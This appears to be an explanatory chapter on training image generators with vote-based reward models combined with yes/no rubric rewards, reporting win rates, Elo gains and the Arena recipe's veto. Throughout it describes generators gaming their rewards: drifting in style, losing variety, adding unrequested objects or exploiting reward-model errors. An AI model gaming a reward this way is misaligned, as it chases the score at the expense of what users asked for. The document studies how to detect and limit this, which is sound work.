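**The reward rises but the win rate in new human votes doesn't.** This is the clearest warning. To check for it, a developer can regularly show people images from the trained and original generators, using new prompts and the same question that the original voters answered. With 400 independent votes, the margin of error is about five percentage points. Another reward model is a poor substitute for these votes, because PickScore easily missed the problems with HPSv2. If the developer also uses the votes to choose which version to keep, the final win rate should be measured with new votes on different prompts.

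**The images lose variety.** Hong and colleagues note that *DRaFT*, an earlier study of training with reward models, found that generators sometimes produced less diverse images and developed visual patterns specific to the reward. Voters in ordinary pairwise comparisons can easily miss this because they see only one image from each generator. A generator that puts every set of mugs in the same golden kitchen could keep winning votes but frustrate a user who wants ten different ideas. A developer can check for this by making 16 images from each prompt before and after training and comparing how much the images within each set differ.

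**The style drifts.** The simplest check is to run the same prompts and seeds through both generators and compare brightness, color and level of detail. Prompts that ask for a particular look, such as a pencil sketch or a gloomy swamp, are especially useful. One slightly darker or more colorful picture may seem fine, but the drift becomes obvious when the images for a hundred unrelated prompts all change in the same way.

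## Adding stated criteria to the votes

If a generator drifts during training, its developer can keep using the reward model trained on votes to score overall appeal. The developer can also add a rubric reward, a training signal computed from explicit questions about an image. Another model usually answers these questions yes or no.

Votes capture some of what makes a picture appealing, which is hard to write down. Specific requirements are easier to write down than to learn from votes. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) includes a real user's prompt for a woman with a silver cross earring in her left ear. A single question can check for the earring, but a reward model could be trained on millions of votes without any of them being decided by such an earring.

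Even common requirements affect few votes. Suppose one prompt in 50 asks for a specific number of objects, and in a fifth of those pairs only one image has the right number. Then only 4 votes in every 1,000 can train the reward model to prefer the correct number, and some of those voters won't have counted the objects.

### Arena's recipe

Ban and colleagues, who trained the preference-only generators in the previous section, also trained versions with stated criteria. They used 10,000 prompts from Arena users. The reward for each image has three parts:

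1. **Preference.** The Arena reward model or PickScore scores the image.
2. **Requested content.** Before training, Gemini 3 Pro turned each prompt into yes/no questions, typically 17 or 18 per prompt. During training, the vision-language model Qwen3.6-27B answers them for each new image. The score is the share of "yes" answers.
3. **Unrequested additions.** Qwen answers another list of questions, about things that should not be in the picture.

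For "three red mugs on a wooden table", there might be six content questions: are there mugs, are there exactly three, are they red, is there a table, is it wooden, and are the mugs on it? Mug image A gets five out of six because of the extra mug, and B gets all six.

Some questions depend on others. If the picture shows only a bare wooden table, the answer to the first question is "no", and the software marks the number, color and position of the mugs as failed without asking the judge about them. Otherwise, in a picture without mugs, the judge might see a red apple and give credit for the color. *Arena-T2I Hard* tested a version without this rule, and that version won 45.8% of comparisons against the version with it.

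The third part exists because a generator can satisfy the content questions by adding things the prompt rules out. One prompt asked for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A generator trained on preference and requested content also put a solid wooden horse on the table, perhaps because that makes "toys" easier to recognize.

But many users welcome additions. Someone who asks for a country road in an Impressionist style may like added flowers. The researchers therefore used Gemini to sort the prompts into 3,140 strict, 4,443 neutral and 2,405 open ones, and the check on additions applies only to the strict ones. For example, "Top down pixel trader space ship with no background" is strict and "cat in red moccasins" is open. When the researchers applied the check to every prompt, the generator sometimes removed harmless scenery and left a flat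 white background.

Two of the researchers labeled 400 prompts themselves to test this sorting. They agreed with the classifier on whether a prompt was strict 89.5% of the time, but they considered 20 of the 120 prompts it called strict to be neutral or open. The check may therefore penalize something the user would have been happy with in about a sixth of the cases where it applies.

The three scores have different scales, so the software normalizes each one before adding them up, by subtracting the current batch's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 points for preference and 0.15 for requested content. If A is 3 points ahead on preference but behind by one of the six questions on content, the fourth mug would barely affect the sum of the raw scores. After normalization, A is 1.5 ahead on preference and 1.1 behind on content, so it still comes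 out narrowly ahead.

### The veto

The researchers first trained a generator on these three parts, then examined 205 of its failures and found two recurring faults. The generator added unrequested, garbled text, and it drifted towards photorealism when the prompt asked for another style, such as a storybook illustration.

The judge answers a fixed question to detect each fault. For garbled text, it looks at the image alone. For photorealism, it compares the image, in both orders, with one that the untrained generator made from the same prompt, and says which looks more like a photograph. The photorealism check applies only when the prompt asks for a non-photographic style.

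If the judge finds a fault, the image loses any positive preference score:

| Normalized preference score | No fault found | Fault found |
|---|---|---|
| +1.2 | +1.2 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The veto removes all the credit the first image had for being appealing. The second image had none, so its score stays the same. The veto doesn't change the scores for requested content or unrequested additions.

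An image earns nothing for passing the check. Suppose the researchers had instead given a bonus to every image without garbled text. The easiest way to get the bonus is to draw no text at all, so a dull picture of a street with blank shop signs would collect it every time. The bonus would be one more score for the generator to chase, with loopholes of its own. With the veto, blank signs bring no reward in themselves. (Clean images still benefit indirectly. Training compares each image with others from the same prompt, so a veto on one image improves the relative position of the rest.)

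Ban and colleagues tested both designs. With the Arena reward model, the generator won 63.5% of comparisons against the untrained version when they used the veto, and 52.6% when they added the detector results as an ordinary reward. With PickScore, the figures were 57.1% and 41.9%.

### What the AI judges preferred

Those percentages come from Gemini 3.5 Flash, which judged the images by the same written criteria as in the preference-only tests. The table shows how often each version of FLUX.2-dev beat the untrained generator on 1,000 prompts. Every version except the first used the Arena reward model. The margins of error are two to three percentage points.

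| Training reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Requested content alone | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference alone | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Preference and requested content | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| The same, plus the additions check on all prompts | 60.5% | 55.6% |
| The same, with the additions check on strict prompts only | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| The same, plus the veto | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the last two models | 66.0% | 57.2% |

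Training on requested content alone made the generator much worse, even though the judges were told to put faithfulness first. Its images lost detail and sometimes the requested style or scenery, so a checklist evidently leaves out a lot of what makes an image good. Training on preference alone gave results no better than the untrained generator's, but training on both gave clearly better ones, according to both judges. This is the best evidence in the table for combining votes with criteria.

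The case for the later refinements is weaker. Limiting the additions check to strict prompts raised Gemini's figure by almost four points but GPT-5.4's by less than one. With PickScore as the preference part, the gain was clear with both judges. The veto made no overall difference, although it changed which prompts the generator lost on. The version without it clearly lost to the untrained generator on 204 prompts and the version with it on 234, but only 92 prompts were in both groups.

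The researchers therefore tried averaging the changes that training had made to the two models' internal numbers. This produced a new generator without further training, and it won 56.0% of comparisons on the prompts that only the version without the veto had lost.

Choosing the best saved version on the same prompts inflates these figures slightly, as it did in the preference-only tests. On the other benchmark's 791 prompts, which were not used for that choice, the three-part reward gave a win rate of 56.3%, compared with 55.6% without the additions check. The averaged model had a win rate of 60.1%.

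### What Arena's visitors preferred

Arena's visitors also voted on some of the trained generators in blind comparisons with other models. FLUX.2-dev scored 1133 points before training, and the averaged trained model scored 1202. By the Elo formula, a 69-point lead means an expected win rate of about 60% over the original. The scores have margins of ±14 and ±13, so the true gain is probably between 50 and 88 points, or a win rate of 57% to 62%.

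Ideogram 4 improved less, from 1204 ± 4 to 1224 ± 13. A 20-point gain means winning about 53% of the time, or between 51% and 55% given the margins. The researchers trained this version on the three-part reward and an extra reward for correct lettering. They didn't use the veto or average any models because they saw no clear sign of reward hacking.

These votes are much better evidence that people like the results than the AI verdicts are. They also provide a check on the AI judges. For the averaged FLUX.2-dev model, the 60% implied by the votes lies between GPT-5.4's 57.2% and Gemini's 66.0%. For Ideogram 4, the judges' figures of 62.3% and 55.3% are both higher than the votes imply. The comparison is rough because an Arena score comes from votes against many opponents, not only the untrained version.

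The votes don't show how much the criteria contributed, because there were no votes on the preference-only versions. The 69 points measure only the effect of the whole recipe. The votes also don't show why the criteria might have helped. Visitors may notice and dislike missing objects, or the criteria may have kept the generator from exploiting errors in the reward model, which would have given nicer pictures even to voters who didn't count the objects.

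The prompts, the training votes and the test all came from the same platform, and several of the researchers work for the company that runs it. New visitors judged new images, so the generator can't have memorized the answers. But it may have learned what Arena's visitors like, and people who don't usually compare image generators may like something else. A vote on another arena or by paid raters would help settle this.

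Each result again comes from a single training run with one random seed. Random variation between runs matters little for the gap between 36.6% and 64.2%, but it could easily account for the gap between 64.2% and 66.0%.

Nobody checked the content questions by hand, either. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, which introduced them, one person answered 1,810 such questions about 100 images, and an earlier version of the Qwen judge gave the same answer 91.9% of the time. At that rate, the judge would get one or two answers wrong for a typical image. The test did not measure whether these were the right questions to ask. When GPT-5.4 rewrote the questions for another 310 prompts, the scores of all 11 image generators fell by 0.05 to 0.09, although no generator moved more than one place in the ranking. The questions therefore seem good enough for comparing generators, but the scores depend on who writes the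 questions.

### Do more votes still help?

Ban and colleagues repeated the three-part training with reward models that had seen different numbers of votes. According to Gemini, these were the win rates against the untrained generator:

| Votes used to train the reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53.7% |
| 100,000 | 60.7% |
| 500,000 | 61.1% |
| About 5.6 million | 64.2% |

More votes seem to help, but probably by less than the table shows. The reward models trained on fewer votes are snapshots from a single training run, which adjusted the model once for every thousand or so votes. The first snapshot had been adjusted only about ten times, so it had too little training as well as few votes. Several passes through the same 10,000 votes might have improved it. The last increase, from 61.1% to 64.2%, is only slightly larger than the margin of error on either figure.

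The result also depends on which model judges the images. PickScore learned from about a tenth as many votes as the full Arena reward model. Gemini rated the generator trained with the Arena model higher (64.2% against 58.1% for PickScore), but GPT-5.4 rated the one trained with PickScore higher (61.1% against 56.1%). If GPT-5.4's ratings are right, the extra five million votes didn't help, though the two reward models also differ in design and in where their votes came from.

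With Gemini as the judge, 10,000 votes with the criteria (53.7%) did at least as well as all 5.6 million votes without them (50.7%). The difference is within the margin of error, and Gemini was also following criteria. Still, a team with a modest set of votes may gain more from writing good questions than from collecting millions more votes.

### Other ways to state criteria

*Arena-T2I Hard* used a simpler reward, with only PickScore and the content questions. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on it and collected 1,899 human votes comparing its images with those from six alternatives. The trained model won 64.1% of the votes, but that average was raised by a 95.5% win rate against a version trained on ImageReward's scoring model. It won 55.9% against the untrained generator, and with roughly 300 votes for that comparison, the true figure could be barely above half.

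They also tried replacing PickScore with questions about aesthetics. The resulting generator won 48.3% of an AI judge's comparisons against the one trained with PickScore, and training it took about ten times as much computing. The difference in quality may be due to chance, but the extra computing is a good reason to rely on the votes to judge how appealing an image is.

The paper's other claim is that a high rank on Arena doesn't predict faithfulness. The researchers tested 11 commercial generators on 310 very long prompts, with about 30 questions each. Recraft-v4 came fourth, although it was 29th on Arena, but it is an exception. The published ranks on this test and on Arena have a correlation of about 0.65, so Arena's votes carry a fair amount of information about faithfulness.

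Ordinary code can check some stated criteria without an AI judge. Li and colleagues trained a generator to draw colored shapes and checked its images with code that finds each patch of color, identifies its shape and counts the shapes. On 160 unrelated prompts, annotators preferred the trained generator to the original 71.6% of the time. A generator trained on both the shapes and an existing reward for following prompts won 58.6% of the time against one trained on that reward alone. The annotators were choosing the image they preferred, so accuracy apparently wins votes, at least when the original generator makes many mistakes. But the code can't measure how pleasant an image is, and in one example, a generator trained only on shapes drew a vase as a flat shape without shading.

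**Criteria for each pair.** Qian and colleagues had annotators write new criteria for every pair of images, then used those criteria to train a reward model called DyCoRM. The model first writes criteria for a pair, then compares the two images on each criterion or overall. Their tests of older models show why this might be useful. ImageReward's scoring model predicted people's overall choices slightly better than GPT-5 did (67.2% against 65.5%), but it was worse at predicting which image was better on one particular criterion (50.3% against 58.8%). Its training on overall choices had not taught it to compare images on a single criterion, such as how readable the lettering is.

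The researchers also built a selection tool, DyCoPick. Several generators make images from one prompt, and the user names criteria or lets the software suggest them. DyCoPick then returns the best image for each criterion, plus an overall pick. For the mugs, it could offer A for its light and B for its accuracy, and let the user decide. The dataset keeps a judgment only if more than 70% of annotators agree on it, so DyCoRM learns little about criteria that people interpret differently, such as "cosy".

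**Criteria from the user.** In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) object that ordinary reward models apply one fixed standard of what is better. Their model takes a criterion in plain language along with the prompt and the image, so the winner can change with the criterion. For example, a teacher who asks for the exact number of mugs for a counting worksheet could get B, while a café owner who asks for a warm atmosphere for a menu could get A.

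Most of the training data, 248,000 pairs, still consists of general preferences. Another 69,000 pairs come with a criterion, which GPT-4o wrote to fit one of the two answers. Real users may express themselves less clearly, or want things that neither image offers. Even people who had instructions found criteria hard to write. The researchers had three doctoral students write and apply the criteria for their test set, then discarded 23% of the items because the criteria were invalid and another 15% because the students disagreed about the answer.

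The test set covers text, video, audio and 3D objects as well as images. Across all five, the model picked the right answer 73.7% of the time when there were no ties, and 65.4% when a tie was a possible answer. Recognizing that two results are equally good by a given standard seems harder than choosing between them.

### Whose priorities?

An obvious objection to all this is that it brings back the designer's weights, which unguided choices were meant to avoid.

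Arena's recipe gives each of its three parts a weight of 1, but the penalty for a given mistake still varies with the prompt and the generator. Nobody set these penalties according to how much people care about each mistake. A wrong number of mugs fails one question in six for a short prompt and one in 18 for a more typical one, so it matters three times as much in the short prompt. Normalization also changes the penalty over time. One failed question in 18 lowers the normalized score by about 0.4 if the standard deviation is 0.15, but by 1.1 if the generator becomes more consistent and the standard deviation falls to 0.05.

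One reply is that the criteria come from the user, because the prompt said "three" and the developer is only holding the generator to it. This is convincing for a strict prompt, such as a product specification, but less convincing if the user wrote "three" without much thought. The recipe makes allowances for loose prompts when checking for additions, but it applies the content questions to every prompt.

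Another reply is that the weights can be fitted to votes. Kao and colleagues fitted weighted rules to 256 votes, then used the rules to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The trained model scored 71.6% on a benchmark of short prompts, compared with 68.8% when they trained it on HPSv3 instead and 65.3% before training. In a test with only 20 prompts, 30 people chose the best of four images, each from a different version of the model. They chose the image from the version trained on the rules 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected from random picks.

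Fitting the weights to votes replaces the designer's priorities with the voters'. If voters overlook the fourth mug, the fitted reward will give counting little weight. A developer who added criteria because voters neglected counting therefore can't rely on their votes to set its weight.

The best reply to the objection that written criteria impose somebody's priorities is probably that training on votes alone does too. The developer chose the voters, the generators and the pairs, and a requirement that rarely decides a vote gets almost no weight. Writing the criteria down at least lets other people see and dispute the weights.

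The objection is therefore strong against presenting the combined score as a measure of what people spontaneously like, but much weaker against using the criteria for training, as long as people can still vote freely on the finished images. FLUX.2-dev gained 69 points on Arena, where visitors could have voted it down if the designer's priorities had made its pictures less appealing overall.
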